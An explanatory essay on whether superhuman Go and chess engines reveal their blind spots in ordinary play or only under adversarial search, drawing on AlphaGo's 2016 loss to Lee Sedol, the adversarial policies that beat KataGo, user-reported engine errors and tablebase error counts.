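# Whether the blind spots of superhuman AI systems show up without an adversary searching for them

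## What a blind spot is and what counts as searching for one

A *blind spot* is a class of situations that a system systematically misjudges although it is far stronger than humans on average. The strongest chess and Go programs, for example, beat every human player by a wide margin, but they occasionally misjudge a position that a competent amateur reads correctly. The best-known cases involve two Go programs. AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, collapsed in one game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine, had been in wide use for about three years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat it, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The second program won nearly every game by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones.

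Lee Sedol was trying to win a match, whereas Wang and colleagues were using a computer to look for a weakness. The difference matters because years of use without a disaster are good evidence that a system has no blind spots if blind spots show up in ordinary use, but weak evidence if they show up only when somebody searches for them.

### The Go that the cases require

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, 361 points in all. A stone never moves once it is on the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group *captures* it and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever occupies and surrounds more points wins.

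An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent cannot usefully play there while the group has other liberties, because the new stone would have none. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both in one move. A group without two eyes can survive by connecting to a safe group or by capturing its attackers before they capture it, and in such a race the players count liberties. A player who misjudges the safety of a large group can lose the whole game at once. A *cyclic group* is a large connected group that forms a ring.

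In a *ladder*, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends to get two, the attacker reduces it to one again, and the pattern repeats one step further along the diagonal. The group dies if it reaches the edge of the board, but if it first meets a stone of the defender's colour it escapes, which is usually ruinous for the attacker. There are few alternatives at each move, but a ladder may last for dozens of moves and its outcome may depend on one stone in the opposite corner. Beginners often learn it before any other tactic.

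### How an engine chooses a move

A modern Go engine combines neural networks with a search. The *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability of being a good one. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from the position. (In KataGo the two are separate outputs of a single network.) Neither plays out any continuation. *Tree search* does that, by walking down possible lines of play one position at a time. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that KataGo uses to choose its path. From each position the search follows the move c with the highest value of

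V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after the move, P(c) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total count for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy network gives a high probability but the search has tried little so far. Each walk adds one position to the tree and counts as one *visit*, and the engine normally plays the move with the most visits. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero searches in the same way.

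Each doubling of an engine's visits raises its rating by a roughly constant number of points. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they studied is as strong as a weak professional when it plays without search, and that it passes the best humans at about 128 visits per move.

However, search does not easily repair an omission in the policy network. With the constants in Wu's paper, a move that has not yet been tried starts up to 0.2 below the average value of its position. Suppose the policy network gives the correct move a probability of one in 10,000. The second term of the formula, 1.1 × 0.0001 × √N, makes up a gap of 0.2 only when N is about 3.3 million. A search of a few thousand visits therefore never tries the correct move, as long as the moves already under examination hold their value.

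The networks learn from *self-play*, in which the engine plays against itself. Training then shifts the policy network toward the moves the search favored and the value network toward the actual results. Since the search usually improves on the raw policy, each round supplies better targets for the next. KataGo's main run in 2019 took 19 days and 4.2 million games, starting from random play and using no human games. To help the search discover unexpected moves, Wu mixed random noise into the policy at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. In informal tests this was not enough, because a good move introduced by the noise could receive a poor first evaluation, after which the search dropped it. Wu therefore forced a minimum number of visits on every move the search had tried. These measures guard against overlooked moves, but the positions still come from games between copies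 of the same engine.

### Blind spots, inaccuracies and lack of strength

Superhuman engines are far from perfect, and Wang and colleagues note that their mistakes are not uncommon. Most of these errors fit no pattern, and removing them requires a better engine in general. A blind spot, by contrast, has a recognisable trigger, and the error recurs when the trigger does. Ladders were an early example. Several engines misread them even with thousands of visits per move, and KataGo overcame the problem only because its developers added a hand-written ladder reader to the network's inputs.

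Losing doesn't prove that an engine has a blind spot either, because any player loses to a stronger one. Wang and colleagues therefore required a circle of results: the *adversary*, meaning the player or program that exploits the weakness, must beat the engine, the engine must beat some baseline player, and that baseline player must beat the adversary. This circle could not occur if strength alone decided games. The test also rules out claiming success by training an ordinary engine for longer than its opponent.

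Their program passed this test by beating KataGo at settings far above human level and then losing to one of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. This comparison has a weakness, because the program chose its moves against humans as if they would reply the way KataGo does. The authors conjecture that a better model of human play would have changed little, since their adversaries worked poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

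The evidence that KataGo beats strong humans comes from ratings rather than a direct match. An older engine, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and games between engines link KataGo to that result. KataGo's estimated rating with 512 visits is about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human at the time. The estimate assumes that strength is transitive, so that whoever beats a strong player will also beat a weaker one. That seems fair among players who are all trying to play good Go. But it fails for an opponent built to exploit one defect in KataGo, and average results against normal opponents could not have revealed this.

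An error in an ordinary game involves no adversary, so the same idea of a blind spot applies to a position instead. The engine misjudges the position and a human judges it correctly, even though the engine would beat that human in almost any normal game.

### Degrees of search

"Without an adversary" is a matter of degree. What varies is how far the choice of situations depends on the system's own mistakes.

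Self-play already involves some searching, since each copy of the engine benefits from the other's errors. Wang and colleagues therefore expected any exploit left in KataGo to be hard to find. Idealised versions of self-play have even been proven to end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training does not meet those ideal conditions, and an engine that never steers toward a certain kind of position gets little practice in it.

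Ordinary opponents create positions that the engine would not have created itself, but they are not looking for defects, and when a game goes wrong for them they learn mostly about their own play. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups before they did.

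A strong player who meets the same engine many times can change plans from game to game while the engine stays the same. If the engine is public, the player can also test ideas on a private copy first. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to be cautious about the ratings of programs on Go servers, and remark that such players are in a sense running adversarial attacks. In a game, trying to win is hard to separate from trying to make the opponent fail, so this kind of play falls between *ordinary use*, in which nobody is trying to make the system fail, and *targeted search*, in which somebody is.

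Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, took another middle course. They tested chess engines deliberately, but on positions drawn from a large database without regard to where the engine might err. They used *consistency checks*, which compare answers that must agree. For instance, if White and Black exchange their entire set-ups, the player to move has the same prospects as before. An engine that gives two very different estimates must be wrong at least once, and the tester can establish this without a stronger player. They found that superhuman chess engines make rare blunders that a novice can recognise.

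Scripted opponents are closer to an attack. Wang and colleagues tried programs that play random legal moves, keep to the outer edge of the board, or mirror the opponent's last move. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to the random player and to the edge player. The newest network, playing Black without search, lost almost half its games to the edge player, but searching with four visits per move made all the scripts ineffective. The scripts still involved some targeted search for weaknesses, because the researchers wrote them after watching what a trained attacker did.

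The most extreme form of search trains an attacker against a frozen copy of the engine, called the *victim*. The attacker plays the victim repeatedly, learns only from its own side of the games, and uses the victim's network to predict the replies. Wang and colleagues' attacker could query that network on any position but could not read its internal weights, and it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Each win steers further training toward the error that produced it, and the victim cannot learn to correct that error because it is frozen.

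### How often a failure comes to light

A failure comes to light only if a triggering situation arises, the system then fails, and somebody notices. The *trigger rate*, t, is the share of uses in which the situation arises. The system fails in a share f of those situations, and people notice a share s of those failures. The chance that a single use brings a failure to light is therefore p = t × f × s.

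The rates can differ widely. Wang and colleagues hand-built a position that Black can win with a simple strategy, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost it as Black 40% of the time. So f is high, but t is practically zero because the position looks like nothing in a real game. Even when a failure occurs, people may not notice it. Fluri and colleagues point out that humans can easily tell whether a chess engine won, but not whether an individual move was right. If an engine blunders and still wins, the result doesn't reveal the blunder. Different degrees of search affect different factors. A trained attacker raises t by bringing the situation about in game after game, while a consistency check raises s without changing t.

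Over n independent uses with the same p, the chance of at least one visible failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a trigger arises once in 500 games, the system then fails half the time, and observers notice every failure, the chance of seeing the failure in any one game is p = 0.1%. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 6% in a series of 63 games and reaches 95% after about 3,000 games. Over a million games, the same rate produces about a thousand failures on average.

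The same calculation also gives the largest p that remains plausible after n uses without a failure. At the 95% level, this is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, p ≈ 3/n, a good approximation for n above 30. After 63 games without a failure, a failure rate of about one game in 21 is therefore still plausible. Medicine has long used this "rule of three" for side effects that a trial did not observe. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

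The bound covers only the failures that observers detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore pairs the rule with the question of how thorough the detection methods were. If observers catch one failure in ten, the bound on actual failures is ten times higher. The rule also applies to subgroups, using the number of games in each. If the trigger came up in only 60 of 3,000 games with no observed failures, the system could still fail in 5% of the cases where the trigger comes up. If the trigger never came up, the games contain no information about f.

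This assumes that the tested uses resemble the later ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general formula for language models, in which each query has its own probability of failure, p, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. They stress that a typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployment has billions a day. Their forecasts still require the test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. They note that data from a trial release can bring the two closer but cannot account for changes over time.

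An adversary is such a change, and also breaks the assumption of independence by reusing a method that has worked. After 3,000 clean games, the bound of 0.1% holds for opponents like those who played them. Against an opponent who can produce the trigger at will, the engine fails at the rate f, which those games may never have measured.

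## AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in March 2016

DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in a five-game match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, a result DeepMind published in January 2016. Professionals who studied those games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, an interview with Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo and attended the match. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth.

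### Game four

Lee played White. He took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence, and then invaded it at the last moment. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9-dan) who commented on the match in English, said Lee had been trying this plan since game two without success. The plan seemed to be failing again. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, and by move 77 Lee had to gain something with his stones in the centre or lose.

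At move 78, Lee placed a stone at L11, between black stones at K11 and M11, a move called a wedge. (Letters count the columns from the left, skipping I, and numbers count the rows from the bottom.) AlphaGo replied at K10, diagonally below it. The stronger reply was L10, directly below the wedge stone, which would have left that stone with a single liberty. An amateur, apetresc (2016), raised L10 on a Go forum the same day, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. After K10, Lee's white group in the centre eventually broke out.

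Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79 but had only realised it around move 87. NPR (2016) reported his explanation that "realised" referred to the output of the value network, which was about 70% for AlphaGo at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo had searched again at moves 81, 83 and 85, so the error was not just a single unlucky calculation.

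From move 87 on, AlphaGo played several moves that made no sense. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf, who works on the Go program SmartGo, singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that cost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. Kierulf attributes these moves to AlphaGo maximising its chance of winning rather than its margin, so that a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. This worked well while AlphaGo was ahead. Once it was behind, sound moves led to a narrow but nearly certain loss, so they scored hardly better than moves that threw points away.

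The search could even favour the bad threats, because it averages over the opponent's replies. Suppose a quiet move leaves Black an 11% chance of winning, while a crude threat leaves 10% if White answers it and 60% if White ignores it. Any competent player will answer, so the threat is worth 10%. But if 5% of the search's visits go to lines where White plays elsewhere, the threat averages 12.5% and ranks above the quiet move. Kierulf argues that whether the opponent answers a threat is a yes-or-no decision, and that the search should assume the best reply instead of averaging. SmartGo handles losing positions by adding a few imaginary points to its own score, so that it keeps playing moves that would win a slightly better position. Kierulf thought this would not suit AlphaGo, whose value network estimated only who was winning, not by how much.

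David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, later defended the program's odd-looking moves in general, asking on Reddit whether a move that gives up points is really bad if it leads to a sure win. That is a fair defence of slack play by a program that is ahead, but it doesn't cover moves 87 and 161, which AlphaGo played after losing its lead. The blind spot caused the mistake at move 79, which lost the lead, and the objective AlphaGo was maximising then led it to play the later bad moves. Those were obvious to spectators, whereas even professionals disagreed about move 79.

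### The probability of one in 10,000

Reports of the game often include the claim that AlphaGo's estimated probability of a human playing move 78 was one in 10,000. This figure comes from DeepMind rather than from commentators. Maddison gave it in the University of Toronto interview, and a member of the Go forum recalled an interview in which Hassabis said it was less than one in 10,000.

The number is almost certainly an output of the policy network, which DeepMind had first trained to imitate expert human moves. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, said in a talk that June that this training used 30 million positions from strong amateurs' online games. Forum members posted notes on the talk in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread started by wineandgolover. The figure is therefore a prediction of how often such players would choose the wedge in that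 position, not a measured frequency, and a network's estimates for events this rare are hard to check.

AlphaGo's search, like KataGo's, gives few or no visits to a move with such a low probability. That explains how AlphaGo could head into the position without allowing for the wedge. It doesn't explain move 79, because by then Lee had played the wedge and its probability no longer mattered. AlphaGo only had to find L10.

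The surprise may still have done some harm. Later in the forum thread about the wedge, after Solomon had argued that L10 was the best reply, another player pointed out that this kind of search can reuse its analysis from earlier turns. AlphaGo would have had almost no analysis of the wedge to reuse, far less than for a move it expected. It took about its usual minute to reply, so it did not make up the difference with extra time. A third player doubted that more time would have helped, since the value network's estimate did not fall until move 87.

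Huang tentatively offered two possible causes. The correct answer may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network may have been weak there because its training set contained too few similar positions. A longer search could fix the first problem, but the second requires different training. The delay until move 87 is consistent with both explanations, because each move brought the refutation closer to the position where the search began.

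### Whether move 78 worked

On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 brilliant and said that it had enabled Lee to win. People at the press conference heard that Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan, had called it divine. Garlock reported that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move did not work. Kim Myungwan, another 9-dan, had already failed to find a working continuation for White after L10 during his live commentary, and Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese professional, also failed to find one afterwards.

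An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, said that he did not see L10 while watching, and Solomon noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, did not examine it in their broadcasts. Their praise of the wedge is therefore weak evidence that it was sound. It is unclear how badly White stands after L10. In one variation that circulated on the forum, White gives up the breakout but reduces Black's territory at the top by about ten points, gains about fifteen on the right, and has a difficult but playable game.

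In a translation preserved in apetresc's thread, Lee said that he had searched for another move and could not find one, and that the praise for the move puzzled him. So the wedge was his best chance in a losing position, rather than a winning move or a trick. AlphaGo still misjudged the position and Lee judged it correctly, although he was a professional of the highest rank.

Leela Zero, an open-source program, learned Go entirely from self-play. In about 2018 an amateur ran one of its smaller networks on the position before move 78, and it never tried the wedge in roughly five million search visits. That is not a fault if the wedge fails against correct play, but when the amateur played the wedge, the program answered it as AlphaGo had. Since it made the same mistake without training on human games, imitation of human play can't be the whole explanation.

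The amateur then let Leela Zero play both sides, and Black still won after departing from AlphaGo's moves at move 83. Perhaps K10 alone did not lose the game, and AlphaGo's next few moves contributed to the loss. A single game between two copies of a program is weak evidence for that, because White may have overlooked chances that Lee would have taken. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a short note from a game-review site, reports that KataGo "would remain calm" and keep a comfortable lead.

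### Whether Lee was searching for a weakness

Lee had no copy of AlphaGo to practise against and no program trained to beat it, but he had played three games against it and used them partly to learn how it reacted. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running log of the match, records Redmond's view that Lee had departed from his true style in the first two games to look for a weakness. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan, thought Lee played difficult moves to unsettle AlphaGo in game one, then tried playing safely in game two. Game three was closer to Lee's usual style, but the Korean commentator Lee Hyunwook thought Lee Sedol made some of his last moves in that game to understand the program better.

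Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) describes game four as similar to a previous game in which Lee had made a key mistake, which he now avoided. Janjevic's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (2016) reports that Lee said after his win that AlphaGo had more difficulty with the black stones and responded badly to unexpected moves.

Both claims rest on very few games. AlphaGo played Black only in games two and four and won one of them. It had White again in game five, so the match offered no further test of the first claim. The second claim is weakened by Lee's earlier games, in which he had played unusual moves without that effect. He could guess that complications were his best hope, but he could not know that AlphaGo would answer this wedge by playing at K10, and he said he played it because he had nothing better.

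Lee's win fell somewhere between ordinary use and a targeted search. He chose a type of game based on AlphaGo's earlier play, which probably made the blind spot more likely to appear, but he did not choose the position because AlphaGo misplayed it. Someone with a private copy of the program could have tried hundreds of such positions and kept the ones that worked, while Lee had one attempt per game, and each game took several hours.

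### Delusions and their repair

At the press conference after game four, Silver said that AlphaGo improved through self-play, which made it hard to say where the holes in its knowledge were, and that a strong player might be able to push it into one. "It's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", he said, according to beSUCCESS. NPR reported that the programmers also said they were not good enough at Go to test for weaknesses themselves.

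The one-in-10,000 figure suggests why AlphaGo's games against itself are a poor test for blind spots. If two copies reached the position before move 78 and White drew its move from the policy network's probabilities, White would play the wedge once in 10,000 tries. Even then, both copies would misjudge what followed. Ratings from such games are also a poor guide to strength against humans. Silver reported that each major version of AlphaGo could give the previous version three extra stones at the start, a very large advantage, and still win. But he warned that a program trained by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself, and that nobody should generalise those results to games against humans.

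DeepMind knew about the problem before the match. Silver wrote on Reddit that, in the period leading up to it, the team noticed that AlphaGo occasionally suffered from what they called "delusions", games in which it would "systematically misunderstand the board", sometimes for many moves. The eight moves between AlphaGo's mistake and the fall in its estimate fit this description closely. Silver's two statements together imply that the team had found this type of error in internal testing but could not tell where it would occur next, or whether they had removed it. AlphaGo's blind spots thus appeared in the laboratory without an adversary, and DeepMind went ahead with the match anyway. Hassabis said afterwards that they had come to Seoul to find the program's weaknesses.

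By the end of June 2016, Huang had reported that the latest version played the position after move 78 correctly. A listener asked him how many similar holes remained in the network. That question is harder, because a program can learn one position and still misjudge similar ones. In September, DeepMind published commentaries by Fan Hui and two Chinese 9-dan professionals on all five games, including AlphaGo's assessments during play (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, 2016).

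According to Silver, DeepMind tried many ideas for the repair and had most success with less built-in knowledge of Go and more reinforcement learning, meaning learning by trial and error from the results of games. The team had been tempted to build in more knowledge, and it did not train against particular delusions. Okun reported from a summit in Wuzhen, China, that AlphaGo Master, the 2017 version, learned from self-play games by earlier versions of AlphaGo. Silver said on Reddit that self-play is already "somewhat adversarial", because each round of training looks for a strategy that beats the previous version. On that view, the repair was itself an automatic search for weaknesses, but it was limited to those that copies of the program could find in each other.

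The best evidence that it worked comes from 100 delusional positions. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Silver said that the fully trained AlphaZero, a successor that learned from random play without human games, judged all 100 correctly. When the team repeated the training from new random starting weights, the program overcame the same delusions in roughly the same order. These results are stronger evidence than a single repaired position, and they suggest that the errors occur at a stage of learning and that further training reliably removes them.

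But these positions came from mistakes the team already knew about. If they were a fair sample of the old delusions, 100 correct answers would suggest that the newer program still fails on at most about 3% of such positions. The test doesn't measure how often the newer program makes errors that the older one did not. KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups, for instance, survived years of self-play. Silver said on Reddit that optimal play is out of reach, "so there will always be weaknesses".

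### Loss rates that fit the match record

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee. If the games were independent and AlphaGo had the same chance of losing each one, the exact 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 0.5% to 72%. The result is therefore consistent with a program that loses to Lee once in 200 games or one that loses most games. These assumptions are also doubtful, because Lee was learning from one game to the next.

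Losses also undercount errors. AlphaGo's move 48 in game five looked to Redmond like a mistake similar to the one in game four, though Hassabis said it might instead have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo recovered and won after 280 moves, so the trouble doesn't show in the result. If move 48 was a second error of the same kind, two of the five games had one, and the interval for the error rate runs from 5% to 85%.

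The older version of AlphaGo that faced Fan Hui also lost games. According to course notes at the University of Alberta, it won the formal games 5–0 but the fast informal games only 3–2. Those two losses did not necessarily involve blind spots, because that version was much weaker and had less time to compute its moves.

Master, by contrast, won all 60 of its fast online games against professionals around New Year 2017, by the usual count. In May it beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen, winning the first game by half a point. By the rule of three, 63 games without a loss are consistent with a loss rate of up to nearly 5%. They rule out a rate of one in five, because a program with that rate would go unbeaten for 63 games less than once in a million attempts. A program with a 1% loss rate would do so about half the time.

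The results alone are weaker evidence than they seem that the repair caused the change. The two records together contain one loss in 68 games. If the risk had been the same in every game, the probability that the loss would fall among the five games against Lee would be 5/68, or about 7%. Master's ability to give a three-stone advantage to the version that played Lee is better evidence of Master's strength, and the 100 positions are better evidence about delusions. Master's opponents also had less opportunity than Lee to expose a weakness. Players in fast games have little time to work out a complicated invasion, and Ke Jie had only three long games.

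## Go and chess engine errors found in ordinary use

AlphaGo was never released, so outsiders could study its errors only in the games DeepMind published. Later open-source engines let anyone with a good graphics card check positions at home, and users began posting the mistakes they found. In 2019, KataGo's developer, David Wu, wrote on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that sponsored the project, that superhuman engines had known weaknesses even in ordinary games. He named long-distance fights and particular unusual shapes, where he said humans could sometimes do better.

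### Ladders

A Go engine without special help for ladders has to read them using only its networks and its search. xela explains in *How LZ reads out ladders* that the policy network may suggest the ladder's next move, but the search may still have to follow the ladder for about 60 moves. The network has difficulty relating stones at opposite ends of a long diagonal with nothing between them. A person reads a ladder once and remembers the answer, but solving it once doesn't help the engine much, because its search examines many variations and has to read the same ladder again in each one.

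Facebook's researchers tested their engine ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions. According to their results, quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 steps per move generally helped, but the engine still made mistakes late in training. Facebook AI (2019) suggested that the engine probably learned ladders by brute force, one length at a time, whereas people quickly grasp the general pattern.

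KataGo's hand-written ladder reader does most of this work for the network. Of the 18 maps of the board that Wu lists among the network's inputs, three mark the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. Another marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. The network then only has to learn how much a working ladder is worth. This is a disadvantage in rare positions where a player should chase a ladder that fails, because the chase gains something on the other side of the board. An engine whose inputs already show that the ladder fails spends less effort on the chase.

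Ladders that involve a further tactic can still cause errors. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, sunshower (2021) found one such error while KataGo was playing Leela Zero, and waited about six months to see whether training would remove it. In December 2021, KataGo's highest-rated network of its size still chose a game-losing move after more than 500,000 playouts (roughly the same as visits). The final network of the previous training run, which ended in June 2020, read the ladder correctly. Wu replied that the engine was misreading a deep tactic and that this was "not exactly a blind spot". The example shows that an engine can get stronger overall and still lose the ability to read a particular position correctly, though one position can't show that a whole class of positions is affected.

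### Liberties of very large groups

Conventional code can count a group's liberties exactly, but a network has to estimate them from patterns. In AlphaZero's original design, each layer of the network combined information only from neighbouring points. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that information therefore needed many layers to cross the board. This limitation matters mainly for large groups, whose last liberties may be at opposite ends of the board.

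A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* refers to positions in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group had only one liberty left. The commenter thinks that networks learn many rules of thumb that almost always work instead of a correct method of counting, and that the exceptions are too rare in training to force a correction.

Leela Zero could also misjudge its own shortage of liberties in a more ordinary fight. In a two-stone handicap game against the engine PhoenixGo, Leela Zero's estimated chance of winning had reached about 90% when it made a threat that filled one of its own liberties. According to *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, its search still hadn't found the danger after 10,000 playouts.

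KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so its network doesn't have to count in the most urgent cases. Wu also added layers that gather information from the whole board at once. These changes don't settle races between large groups, which may each have many more than three liberties. The players may share some of those liberties, eyes of different sizes count differently, and three or four groups may be involved. Wu told Go Magic that there are too many such combinations for training to cover them all. (He had also seen ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero misjudge cyclic groups a couple of years before Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, as he recalled in *Ars Technica article about go*.)

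The problem is worse in small networks. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* download page, a network with only six blocks of layers can't process the whole board and may be unusually weak, for its general strength, with very large groups and capturing races.

### The Flying Dagger opening

Go players have standard sequences for the corners, called *joseki*, which usually give both sides a fair result. Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is one of the most complicated, with many branches that lead to long fights in which one wrong move can be ruinous. If an engine trained by self-play misjudges a key move early in a variation, it rarely reaches the positions in training that would correct the mistake.

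KataGo's developers tried to repair this by starting some self-play games from outside positions. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* reports that between 5% and 10% of the training used positions from human games and other outside sources. Some served as ordinary starting positions, while others were "hint" positions, in which the program guaranteed extra search for a possibly good move that the network rated unlikely. KataGo still played out the games itself, so it learned from its own results rather than by copying human moves. According to the release notes, the new networks should handle the Flying Dagger significantly better, though perhaps still imperfectly.

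The improvement did not show up in KataGo's self-play ratings, so a developer relying on those ratings alone would have seen no reason to keep the repair. KataGo's training history lists its deepest network at 1,687 after 117 days, before the developers introduced outside positions, and between 1,680 and 1,698 over the next four weeks. The later gains came from changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment. According to the release notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker in games against earlier ones, because they had to learn shapes that rarely arose in those games.

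Wu had tried a much more intensive version of this method in 2019, on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a problem collection from 1713. The problem contains a very rare formation that engines misjudged almost completely. KataGo played itself on 28 graphics processors for a week, and about 70% of the games started from positions in this problem. Wu reported on the Jane Street blog that KataGo then found most of the surprising moves known to human analysts and proposed three new ones. In some lines it still needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

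### Three documented games

Park Junghwan played White against Kang Dongyun in a training league for South Korea's national Go squad on 29 April 2020, according to the game record. The coaches later chose one of Park's moves as the best of 2020. Fairbairn, who saw the move immediately, reports in *AI misses move of the year* that the coaches liked it because Park had planned it well in advance and because AI had overlooked it, though they did not say which AI.

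At move 88, Park placed a stone at G5, where Black could capture it at once. In KataGo's continuation, Black captures it but loses two neighbouring stones, and White's group breaks out into the centre. Another forum member, Bill Spight, suggested that engines rarely find sacrifices that take away a liberty in a long capturing race, because few self-play games contain them.

Forum members tested the claim themselves. A medium-sized KataGo network failed to find G5 in 200,000 playouts. One user ran KataGo on a phone, where it considered the move only after 8,900 visits and gave White a 16.9% chance of winning with it, compared with 73.9% for J6. The program immediately rated White as winning once he played G5 on the board, but the low estimate returned when he took the move back. A larger network from March 2021 found G5 with settings that made it search unlikely moves more often. Wu confirmed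 that older networks had trouble with the move and said that newer ones should find it, especially with those settings.

Wu's analysis also weakens the coaches' comparison between Park and the unnamed AI. G5 was strong only because Black had just made a mistake by connecting solidly at M8. If Black had connected at N8 instead, the same sacrifice would have been about six points better for Black, and White should have chosen another line. An engine that predicted N8 was therefore right not to plan G5 in advance, and missing G5 was an error only once Black had played M8.

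The second game, between the Japanese professionals Ueno Asami and Fujisawa Rina, took place on 19 June, apparently in 2023. Ueno, playing Black, cut at K14 on move 159. countingtls reported that engines needed more than 10,000 playouts to identify the cut as a very good move, and with fewer they sometimes rated it a blunder. They reportedly needed millions to detect that the cut endangered a white group around M10, though most human players could judge this. The post names KataGo and the Chinese engine Golaxy but doesn't specify the network or settings.

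A user who tried the position on KataGo's highest-rated network got a different result. The network ranked the cut at K14 first after only 25 visits, and after 100,000 it rated the cut about 6.5 points above the next best move. The same user doubted that Black could kill the group, and thought the best result was a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. countingtls replied with a variation in which the group died, and said the game's commentator had worked it out too. The evidence that some engines undervalued the cut is therefore fairly good, but the more striking claim about millions of playouts depends on whether Black can kill the group, which the two users never settled.

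KataGo made the third error in a game against itself. An amateur, dhu163, was looking through the game and could not understand why Black had resigned (*a rare katago l&d issue*, 2021). After about an hour, he confirmed that White's large group was safe in the final position. But one move earlier, at move 173, Black could have killed it by playing D11 instead of D14. White should have protected the group there on the previous move. Both copies of KataGo missed this, so the game looked like a normal win for White.

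KataGo still rated White 30 to 50 points ahead when dhu163 entered the killing move. The estimate reversed only after he played the variation out to the end. He thought the problem was probably professional level, but that a human could still solve it.

Wu replied that search has a "surprisingly limited" ability to fix a network's errors of judgement. People change their assessment of a group during a game when their reading contradicts it, but KataGo's network does not. If the network wrongly evaluates a group as alive, it may repeat the mistake in thousands of positions further down the tree, and the search then averages those wrong estimates. This differs from the policy network missing a move, because the search may examine the right move and still reject it.

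Wu welcomed the example and expected more training to fix the error eventually. To speed this up, he offered to start about 0.0001% of training from positions in that game. He also treated the reports by Fairbairn and sunshower as useful material. The user who checked the Ueno game asked for its record to use in training. All these reports concern old networks. KataGo's public training run has since passed 106 million games, and in August 2026 the developers began moving it to transformers, a different type of network.

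### Error rates against perfect play

Nobody knows how many positions users looked at for each error they reported, so the reports don't give an error rate. The user who checked the Ueno game gave only an impression, remarking that such blind spots occur "all of the time". Endgames with known solutions make it possible to count errors in a fixed set of positions.

Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces and stored these results in *tablebases*. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, including the kings. The test covered every distinct legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million positions. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Winning more slowly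 than necessary did not count.

Without search, the strong network made 47,586 mistakes, about one in every 435 positions. With 400 search visits per move, it made 714, about one in every 29,000. A much weaker network from early in training made mistakes in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with 400 visits.

The error rate varied widely between types of position. In the queen-against-rook endgame, where only 3.4% of positions were draws, the strong network without search failed in 2% of drawn positions but only 0.15% of won ones. More generally, the network made more errors on positions whose distance from checkmate was rare. This fits the idea that networks misjudge situations they seldom meet, although Haque and colleagues had not counted how often each kind occurred in self-play.

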